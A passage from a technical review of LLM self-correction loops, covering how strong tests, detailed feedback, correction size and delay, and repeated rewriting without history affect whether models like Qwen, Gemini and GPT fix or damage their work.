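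Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests before the final count. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the figure is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches rejected. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether gives 1,683 rejected patches, still about 15% of the total.

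Other standards give higher failure rates. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave agents additional requirements with each task, of the kind that come up in code review, and tested whether their patches met them. Of 644 patches that fixed the reported issue, 221 (34.3%) broke at least one of these requirements. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench's automated grader, and found that the maintainers would not merge many of them. Maintainers can reject a patch for reasons other than incorrect behavior, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a test was missing.

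Choosing the right existing tests helps only a little. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B's patch had passed a test chosen by the agent. In about half of the runs, the agent had used the test file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, presumably in a version without them. Of those patches, 28% still failed the hidden tests, compared with 40% when the agent had run other tests from the project.

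Agents can write more tests themselves, but these are often unreliable. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) ran agents' tests for 619 software issues on 82,579 patches that the official tests had classified as correct or incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the original fault and judged every patch correctly for 9.2% of the issues, the highest share of any agent. The study excluded issues that most agents could reproduce, so results on ordinary issues would probably be better.

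For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's test for an issue in the web server Caddy ignored the order of network addresses, which the official tests check. It also required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. It therefore accepted an incorrect patch and rejected a correct one. The issue description mentioned neither behavior, so even the official verdict is open to dispute.

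Undetected errors do further damage when later work builds on them. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend software features in stages without telling them whether earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. The new behavior added in a stage worked 22.6% of the time when the previous stage had failed and 70.2% of the time when it had succeeded. Some of that difference is probably because some features are hard at every stage. But the agents also rarely had a chance to recover, because they did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

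### What a failure report adds

When a checker detects an error, it may report only that something is wrong, or it may also report where the error is, what the checker observed there and which changes are allowed.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested which of these details help. Two small models wrote plans of up to four commands for 50 text adventure games, with four attempts per game. A program ran each plan and reported any command that the game did not allow. The table shows how many games the models won with each kind of feedback.

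| Feedback after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed value and allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

The list of allowed commands made most of the difference, and the format made almost none. But the experiment doesn't show that the other two details, the error's location and the observed value, are useless. The original message gave the number of the invalid command, and the prompt included the rejected plan, so the models could already find both.

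The list of allowed commands may also have given the model extra information about the state of the game. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The 12 allowed commands included taking a spork from the chest, which gave the model a possible replacement and confirmed where the spork was. With the full feedback in prose, only 2 of the 15 games that Qwen lost ended with an invalid command. The other 13 losses must have had other causes, such as valid plans that missed the goal.

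Extra attempts helped little without extra information. On a subset of 15 games, Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four attempts to eight. With the original error message, Qwen still won 4 games and Llama still won 2. With full feedback, Qwen's wins rose from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

Liang and colleagues also compared two feedback formats, raw test logs and a structured summary of at most two failures. In 240 of the 252 runs in which a visible test failed, the final verdict was the same for both formats, and each format did better in six of the others. Raw logs from a failed test often include the expected result, so the summary probably added little information.

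### Detailed feedback or another guess

Even with accurate, detailed feedback, revising an answer may work no better than making a new attempt. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared the two approaches using GPT-4 and problems whose solutions a simple program can check completely. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it has to color points so that no two linked points share a color. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unrelated words.

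In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 judged its own answers. In the other conditions, the checking program judged them, and the loop stopped when it accepted one. The feedback conditions allowed up to 15 rounds. Each fresh attempt used the original prompt, with no record of earlier failures. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved.

| Task | Single attempt | Self-critique | Program says only "wrong" | Program gives first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
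|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique did worse than a single attempt on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. The external program never made this mistake, and it improved results on every task. Choosing the most common of 15 answers without a checker scored about the same as a single attempt, so repeated guessing alone did not explain the gains.

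Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback matters little, and that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses with a reliable checker. Results on three of the tasks support this, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh attempts. Identifying the first invalid action in a plan also shows that the steps before it can be carried out, which may explain why this feedback was so useful. The tests used GPT-4, and newer models may make better use of detailed feedback.

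The checking programs in this experiment tested every requirement for a correct answer. With an ordinary test suite, 25 fresh attempts would also give the model more chances to produce a wrong program that happens to pass.

### Specifications that run but are wrong

Sometimes the feedback stops while errors remain. A model can translate a word problem into a formal specification and leave the calculation to a program called a solver. The solver reports syntax errors, but if the specification omits a rule or states the wrong goal, the solver may run normally and solve the wrong problem. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) calls this the silent region. In the paper's logic and planning tasks, nearly all wrong specifications ran without an error, so a loop that repaired only errors the solver reported did no better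 than a single attempt.

Asking the model to review specifications that run gives it more feedback, but much of that feedback is wrong. In experiments by Vaccarino and colleagues, this review broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%) and fixed fewer incorrect ones. Their system, DRAGO, broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%), and its average accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher.

DRAGO replaces the model's review with fixed checks that don't need the correct answer. Some confirm that names and types match their declarations. Others rerun the solver with parts of the specification removed to locate a conflict. Still others compare details such as the number of objects with the problem text. The model still writes the repair, but DRAGO keeps it only if the checks then find fewer problems and the repair meets several other conditions.

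The 1.3% therefore reflects both better diagnosis and the rule for accepting repairs, though diagnosis had the larger effect on accuracy. When Vaccarino and colleagues added the rule to the model's own reviews, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on average, and DRAGO still did 7.1 points better. Removing the rule from DRAGO lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on logic tasks, 1.8 on constraint problems and 0.9 on planning.

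In logic tasks with two Claude models, DRAGO's checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications and 42.6% of the correct ones, giving a discrimination (J) of 0.53. The models' reviews flagged every wrong specification but also 90.6% of the correct ones, giving a J of 0.09. Despite DRAGO's many false alarms, its acceptance rule blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer.

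The checks can also miss a constraint that the specification leaves out, because the specification can still be consistent and run normally without it. Even when a check flags a wrong specification, it may not have found the mistake that made the answer wrong.

### Checking claims during reasoning

A final answer contains little information about the reasoning behind it. Checking each step adds measurements and can catch an error before the model builds on it. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, did this for mathematics while the model was still writing.

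Their program picks out each completed equation and compares the numerical values of its two sides, substituting sample numbers for any variables. A check takes about 25 milliseconds and doesn't use another language model. If the two sides differ, the program stops the model, deletes whatever it wrote after the faulty step and adds a short message with the two values. The model then continues from there. The program interrupts it at most three times per question.

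On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models used only 6% to 7% more tokens. Accuracy on answers with at least one failed check was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher than on similar answers from uninterrupted runs, and it hardly changed on the remaining answers.

The method can't detect mistakes in prose, a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation based on a false premise. In the published figures, without interruptions, Qwen3-4B got 76.6% of its answers wrong, but only about 22% of all its answers contained an equation that failed the check. So at least seven in ten of its wrong answers contained no error that the checker could detect.

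For Qwen3-30B, the checker flagged more than half of the answers, although only 37.6% were wrong without interruptions, so many flags must have been false alarms or caught slips that the model would have overcome without help. The added message also begins with "Wait", and Tsui found that this word alone could prompt models to correct their own errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from interrupting the model at the right moment rather than from the numbers in the message.

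## Corrections that are too weak, too strong or too late

A loop can fail even when its feedback is accurate and complete, because the correction may be the wrong size or come at the wrong time. Engineers describe the size of the correction with the loop gain, k, which is the correction made in one round divided by the error it responds to. If a draft is 30 words too long and the model removes 15, the gain is 0.5.

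### The size of the correction

Each round takes k times the error away from the error, so:

next error = (1 − k) × current error

The table follows a draft that starts 30 words too long. Negative numbers mean that it has become too short.

| Gain (k) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 30 | −15 | 7.5 | −3.75 | 1.9 |
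| 2 | 30 | −30 | 30 | −30 | 30 |
| 2.2 | 30 | −36 | 43.2 | −51.8 | 62.2 |

With a gain between 0 and 1, the draft approaches its target from one side. This can be slow. At a gain of 0.1, the draft is still about 13 words too long after eight rounds. With a gain between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots the target, but by less each time. At exactly 2, the draft swings between 30 words too long and 30 too short forever. Above 2, the swings grow. The editor in the earlier example, who turned a 10-word excess into a 15-word shortfall, had a gain of 2.5.

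The gain can also be negative, which means the correction goes the wrong way. At a gain of −0.2, a draft that is 30 words too long becomes 36 and then 43.2 words too long, so the error grows without changing sign.

### Corrections based on old errors

Suppose a writer and a reviewer work at the same time, so each review describes the draft from one round earlier. The draft starts 30 words too long. The writer cuts 30 words, which makes the length exact, but the next review still describes the longer draft, so the writer cuts another 30. If the writer keeps correcting the full reported error (a gain of 1), the actual error goes 30, 0, −30, −30, 0, 30, 30 and keeps repeating. With current feedback, the same gain would fix the length in one round.

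If the correction responds to the error from ℓ rounds ago, the rule becomes:

next error = current error − k × error ℓ rounds ago

Itkin (2026) proved in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that this loop settles only if k is above 0 and below 2·sin(π/(4ℓ + 2)).

At the limit, the error swings like a wave that neither grows nor shrinks. A wave changes fastest a quarter of a cycle after its peak. In the loop, the largest correction comes ℓ rounds after the peak, plus half a round because a change runs from one round to the next. A full cycle therefore lasts four times ℓ + ½ rounds, or 4ℓ + 2. In a wave of that length, the largest change from one round to the next is 2·sin(π/(4ℓ + 2)) times the wave's height. The loop's largest change is k times the height, so the limit is k = 2·sin(π/(4ℓ + 2)).

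| Delay in rounds (ℓ) | Gain must stay below | Length of one swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

A gain of 0.5 is cautious when feedback has no delay, but with a delay of five rounds it takes a draft from 30 words too long to 67.5 too short and then to almost 139 too long. An agent with slow feedback therefore needs to make smaller corrections or wait until the feedback reflects the latest draft.

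### Success rates with exact feedback

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* measured how well 19 models correct a draft when the feedback is accurate and complete. Each model wrote a draft, and a program listed every remaining violation of the instructions. The model then revised it up to eight times, and the loop stopped at the first draft that met all the requirements. The same program determined whether the run had succeeded, so a wrong or incomplete report could not cause a failure.

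The tasks were of three types, with 480 of each. Exact-length tasks set a target length between 10 and 500 words and required the text to keep several given words or phrases. Lexical tasks required certain words, sometimes in fixed positions or at the ends of sentences. Compositional tasks set a number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

Average success over the three types ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0%, and both it and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 99% of the time or more on every type. The best current models therefore handle this kind of correction almost perfectly, and the problems described below come from weaker models.

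The table shows the percentage of exact-length tasks that some of the models had solved at each stage.

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 16.5 | 29.6 |
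| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol rarely hit the target on the first draft and still missed most targets after one correction, so its final score depended on repeated feedback. On compositional tasks, however, it got 96.5% right at the first attempt, which left little to correct.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% over the three types, compared with 72.6% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and 56.0% for Qwen3 32B. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where possible in the models they ran themselves, which may have lowered the Qwen3 models' scores. Formatting also affected results. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.0% of the exact-length tasks with its usual chat format and 47.7% with a plain-text one.

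The differences in success between models come mostly from how they revise, rather than from the quality of their first drafts. The researchers tested this by having different models revise the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Starting from GLM-4's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 itself in only 8.3%.

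If a model failed only because its corrections were too small, more rounds should let it succeed. The researchers continued 144 failed runs, 24 from each of six models, for up to 32 rounds. Only 12 succeeded, and 10 of those were Llama runs. Another 19 ran out of space in the prompt. Most of the runs had stopped making progress, and failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

### Measuring the gain directly

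The same study measured the gain of ten open-weight models. The researchers kept a text fixed and changed only the target, using feedback to ask the model to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They compared the actual change with the requested one. They drew a response curve for each model from 24 texts and got curves of a similar shape from 48 new texts.

Some models had what engineers call a dead zone, a range of errors that produces no response. When told to change its draft by anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more, Qwen3 30B-A3B made a median change of zero. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when the draft was too long, but it added too few when the draft was too short. So a model's gain can be above 1 in one direction and below 1 in the other.

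The published rates also show how often a single edit fell into each range of gain. In the table, "base" means the model before it was trained to follow instructions.

| Model | No change in length (k = 0) | Wrong direction (k < 0) | More than twice the request (k > 2) | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 46.2% | 23.1% | 28.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 4.1% | 17.0% | 73.1% |
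| Qwen3 8B, base | 35.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.8% | 2.8% | 11.4% | 36.0% |

Instruction training fixed most of Llama's failures to respond, but it made Qwen more likely to leave the length unchanged. Llama still overcorrected by a factor of more than two in about one edit in six. These overcorrections may not make its errors grow over several rounds. Most of them were probably responses to requests to change the length by one or two words, in which case the error would stay small and the length would hover around the target.

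That may also explain why Gemma 2 9B solved only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, compared with Llama's 79.4%, even though its median edits followed the requests fairly closely in both directions. An edit of about the right size usually misses an exact target by a word or two, so a model that keeps making small changes near the target has more chances to hit it than one that stops changing the text.

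Failure to read the feedback is probably not the main cause of the dead zones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Qwen3 8B's internal activity just before it wrote an edit. On new texts, the classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88.0% of the time. The model itself changed the length in the right direction in only 47.4% of edits, though that figure covers a wider range of requests. The information was present in the model, but the model may not have been able to use it when writing.

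The gain measured in one edit only weakly predicted what happened in full runs. Across nine models, predictions from each model's own curve were off by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all nine. But for six of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B, assuming that the length would not change gave better predictions than the model's own curve. The formula with a constant k therefore describes these loops only loosely.

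The study also found little sign of errors that grew without limit. The seven models that the researchers used through an online service, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, together failed in 650 exact-length runs. In 90.2% of these, no earlier draft was closer to the target length than the final one. The study did not measure response curves for these seven models, so their gains are unknown.

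### Weak responses to good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models underuse good feedback on questions of fact and reasoning. (Its lead author is not the Jiang who led the other study.) A model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. The nine tasks included mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication.

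The feedback came in three kinds. The simplest was only a notice that the answer was wrong. The model wrote the second kind itself after seeing the correct answer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the third, with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback before the model received it.

More detailed feedback improved accuracy. With feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On the AIME, the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below their targets, or roughly five to seven of the 30 problems.

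The GPQA score was high, but each question has only four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two options on multiple-choice questions. In one example, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Scout then received feedback hinting that a different crop came first, but answered wheat again.

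To find out whether bad feedback caused the failures, the researchers used o4-mini to classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and version, to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with its labels 96% of the time. However, a model that interpreted the feedback correctly but couldn't do the mathematics would look much the same as one that didn't use the feedback. Feedback that can't include the answer is also of limited help when the model lacks a fact it needs.

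Jiang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Overconfidence did not explain the failures. A model's confidence in its first answer showed no consistent relation to how much it improved.
- Nor did familiarity. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- Harder problems did not always produce more resistance. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
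- Different models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 163 MMLU Pro questions that at least one of three Llama models never solved, all three failed on only 30.

These tests make simple explanations less likely, but they leave the cause unknown.

Making the models' answers more random in later rounds barely helped. A stronger measure was to draw 25 answers, discard those already known to be wrong and choose one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy further but still not to the target, so the models' tendency to repeat their answers was only part of the problem.

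Newer models show the same weakness to different degrees. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 842 revisions that models made after receiving feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 44% of the revisions as dealing with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

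In one example, GPT-5.2 had a system prompt with instructions to give advice on side jobs and decline other topics. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, then received feedback that it should have declined. In each later attempt, it kept the answer and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to commissions.

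Yen and colleagues also show that better feedback can produce much stronger corrections. On tasks that required specialist knowledge, models eventually met 73.8% of the requirements they had failed at first if the critic had access to the marking criteria. Without that access, the figure was 36.8%, almost the same as for separate attempts with no feedback (36.5%). A weak improvement can therefore mean that the feedback adds little to what the model could work out alone.

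Gains over several rounds can also come from the extra attempts. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) found that 13 open-weight models gained little more from their own feedback than from simply trying again, but much more from feedback by the strongest outside teachers. However, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that on hard reasoning tasks, GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of a teacher's comments.

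Small models can even become more likely to make a tool call after the prompt shows that call failing, as six did in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026). Before the prompt showed the failure, that exact call was the model's most likely output on none of the test items. Afterward, it was the most likely output on 19% of them. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the prompt, and the error message did little to offset it.

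### Delayed verification among several agents

Itkin's formula is part of a wider model in which agents exchange beliefs, represented as numbers. In every round, each agent's belief moves toward its neighbors' beliefs, and a delayed correction from a verifier pulls it toward the truth. If messages between agents are delayed as long as the corrections, the two effects add up, and their combined gain must stay below the limit for that delay.

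Itkin tested the effect of delay with six language models and eight numerical questions. Three agents gave estimates and revised them over 21 rounds. A separate program with the correct answer calculated a suggestion for each agent. The suggestion was the agent's current estimate minus half its error, using either the current error or the error from five rounds earlier. Itkin prompted the agents to follow the suggestion and the other agents' estimates, and not to use their own knowledge.

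With the five-round delay, the average estimate went both clearly above and clearly below the correct answer in 96% to 100% of runs for five of the models, and in 58% for Mistral-Nemo. Without the delay, this happened in 4% of runs for Phi-4 and in none for the others.

The program produced most of this pattern. It set the gain at 0.5 and the delay at five rounds, and a loop with those values overshoots even without a language model. The models only had to pass on the program's suggestions, and they mostly did, although Mistral-Nemo apparently followed them less closely. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary verifier, which writes comments and may be wrong, acts like this program. It also can't show whether the swings would keep growing, because one full swing takes about 20 rounds at these settings.

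Itkin has also corrected an earlier conclusion that only a small gain combined with a short delay was stable in the experiment. The original code overstated the delays by one round, so runs labeled 1 and 6 had actual delays of 0 and 5. With no delay, the limit on the gain was 2, so an agent that followed the suggestions exactly at a gain of 1.5 would have settled, with its error halving and changing sign each round. With a real delay of one round, the limit would have been 1 and the same gain would have been unstable.

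Models choose their own corrections in a supply chain test called the Beer Game. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Deliveries take time, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) explains that many players forget the beer already on its way. They order again, much as the writer above cut the same 30 words twice, and small changes in demand become large swings further up the chain.

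*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of language-model agents amplified orders in the same way, though their orders varied much less than human players' orders did. Sharing information among the agents reduced the variation. No program set how strongly the models reacted, so this result is better evidence than Itkin's experiment that models can overreact to delayed feedback on their own. However, the agents were managing stock levels, not revising a piece of work.

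### Where gain has no clear meaning

Gain requires an error with a size and a direction, such as a word count that is over or under its target. When an answer is simply right or wrong, there is no way to tell whether replacing one wrong answer with another brought the model closer, and the model can't overshoot the correct answer.

Itkin ran into this problem in a second study of whether a five-round delay made errors fluctuate more, using 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier. Agents often declined to answer, which is neither right nor wrong, so only 18 of the questions had a clear score for every agent throughout the period of interest under both conditions. Depending on how the missing scores are filled in, the delay could have increased or reduced the fluctuations. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, going from 11.8% to 11.1% on one set of questions and staying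 at 7.8% on the other.

For right-or-wrong answers, the repair rate (α) and the damage rate (β) are the better measures. Over a large set of tasks, their sum replaces k, because each round removes a fraction α + β of the distance to the accuracy ceiling.

These terms help explain the plateaus in *Feedback Friction*. The loop never revised a correct answer, so β was zero. If every question had the same repair rate, accuracy would have kept rising toward 100%. Instead it levelled off, which suggests that the models corrected their answers to some questions quickly and to others almost never.

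Coding tasks fall in between. The number of failing tests is a rough measure of the error's size, but a single wrong line can cause one failure or ten. Fixing one line might therefore remove most of the measured error or hardly any of it, regardless of how the model usually responds.

When a task has several requirements, correcting one can disturb another. If a text is 30 words too long and a model removes exactly 30 words, its gain for length is 1, but it may delete a phrase that the text had to keep. Yen and colleagues found that many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. This was most common on tasks with many separate criteria. Engineers describe such systems with a table of gains, which shows how each correction affects each error. A loop can be unstable even if every correction looks right on its own.

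## Loops that settle or cycle when no history is kept

Some self-correction loops show the model only the latest version of its work. This can happen when one agent passes a file to another, or when the earlier versions no longer fit in the prompt. The model can then reverse a change from the previous round without any sign that it is returning to an earlier version.

### Fixed points, cycles and transients

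If the model, the instructions and the settings stay the same, and the model always chooses the most likely next token, each version of a text completely determines the next one. The loop applies the same function, f, again and again:

next version = f(current version)

A fixed point is a version that the model returns unchanged. A cycle is a series of two or more versions that leads back to its first version. Versions before a fixed point or cycle are transient. Suppose a model turns A into B, B into C, C into D, and D back into C. If the loop starts from A, then A and B are transient, and C and D form a cycle of length 2.

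Every loop of this kind must end in a fixed point or a cycle. A model can only write texts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible texts is finite, and a long enough run must produce one of them twice. Because the same text always leads to the same next text, the loop then repeats everything that followed the first time. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) gives this proof for a model that writes one token at a time, and the same argument works for a loop that rewrites whole documents.

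The proof puts no useful limit on how long this takes. Even for GPT-2, a small early model that has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time, the number of possible texts has more than 4,800 digits. The proof also applies whether the texts are good or bad, so a fixed point can be a wrong answer, and a cycle can consist entirely of wrong answers.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, showing them only the latest wording. When the models always chose the most likely token, they typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models chose tokens partly at random, they produced many more different sentences. With random choice, a loop can leave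 a cycle. It eventually keeps revisiting the same set of versions, but that set may be very large.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and then in batches with other prompts. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer differed from the 58th token onward. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) links such differences to rounding errors and reports that the differences almost disappear when the computer stores numbers more precisely. A small rounding error could therefore push a real loop out of a fixed point or cycle.

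### Repeated bug-fixing without tests

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) is the most detailed study of such loops on a task with right and wrong answers. The researchers took 20 programming contest problems and 40 C++ submissions to each, some correct and some not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked for bugs and fixed them for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the model saw only the current program, without tests, earlier versions or a description of the problem. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem, which averaged 23 per problem.

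The models made their changes in one of two ways. In whole-file editing, the model wrote out the entire program again. In search-and-replace editing, it named the single most important bug, quoted the lines to change and wrote replacements, which a script then inserted.

The table shows the repair and damage rates at temperature 0 and the accuracy ceiling they imply. The rates cover all rounds of a run, so even a run that starts with a correct program has a repair rate, which is how often the model fixes a program it has broken.

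| Model and type of edit | Starting programs | Repair rate (α) | Damage rate (β) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, search-and-replace | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini, search-and-replace | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini, whole file | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen, search-and-replace | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
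| Qwen, search-and-replace | Incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen, whole file | Incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

Among runs that started with correct programs, Qwen did the most damage with search-and-replace edits. Its damage rate of 0.424 was about ten times its repair rate of 0.041, which puts the ceiling at about 9%. The ratio was even worse when the programs started incorrect, but so few of those became correct that the damage rate is uncertain.

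With whole-file edits, the damage rate was four to six times the repair rate in runs that started with correct programs. Wang-Lin and colleagues describe the two rates as similar, but that fits only some of the runs that started with incorrect programs.

The ceilings are projections, and accuracy at temperature 0 may level off at a different value. The formula assumes that a correct program is equally likely to be broken in every round, but a correct program that reaches a fixed point stays correct. The researchers also ended each temperature-0 run at the first repeated version, so the rates exclude the unchanged rounds that would have followed. At temperature 0.7, the damage rate for Gemini's whole-file edits to correct programs was only 1.5%, probably partly because the count includes many unchanged rounds. Search-and-replace edits were still harmful at that temperature. When Qwen started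 with correct programs, its damage rate was 19.0% and its repair rate was 0.5%, which implies a ceiling of about 3%.

The rates also depend on a program's past, even though the model isn't shown it. With search-and-replace edits, Qwen repaired programs about ten times as often in runs that started with correct programs as in runs that started with incorrect ones. Undoing a recent bad edit is presumably easier than finding a bug the original programmer left.

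### Cycles and false stops

In the first round of one published cycle, Gemini changed "l - k + 1" to "l - k" in a line that calculates the length of part of an address. In the second round, it changed the line back. Each time, its explanation supported the version it was replacing. Without a record of the previous round, the model could not detect that it had already made and reversed this change.

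Some cycles contained only correct programs, some only incorrect ones, and some both. In a cycle of length 2 that contains both, the program is correct after every second round, so whether the user gets working code depends on whether the round limit is odd or even. Comparing each version with all earlier ones would reveal the cycle, but not which version to keep.

A loop can stop on its own without the model having found the code free of bugs. With search-and-replace edits, the program also stayed the same when the model quoted lines that weren't in the file, or replaced lines with identical ones. In one case, Gemini said a misplaced "break" statement ended a loop in the program too early, then replaced the passage with an exact copy. Other runs ended when the model filled its output with repetitive comments.

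Search-and-replace edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits. They also took more rounds to reach a fixed point or cycle and produced more of the repetitive output. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model that rewrites the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a small edit in one place may require another elsewhere in a later round. They also suspect that a model has often learned only one correct way to write a given program. It can produce that version when it rewrites the whole file, but when it has to make a small edit to a different correct solution, it may treat the difference as a bug.

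The researchers tested whether the written reasoning that comes with search-and-replace edits caused the extra cycling and longer runs. They had Gemini write the same kind of reasoning before a whole-file edit, and the difference remained. The reasoning is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of edit size. The search-and-replace prompt also limited the model to one bug per round, which could lengthen the runs by itself.

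### An internal signal for "buggy code"

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen for a signal that drives the edits. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug and kept the cases in which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. They then averaged the model's internal activity for each group and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction that points from "no bug" toward "bug".

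From about the 19th layer of the network, this direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. It seems to encode something more general than the letter the model was about to write as its answer ("Y" or "N"). The direction was no more similar to the one that separates those two letters than a random direction would be, and shifting the activity along it also changed how many problems the model counted in a different task.

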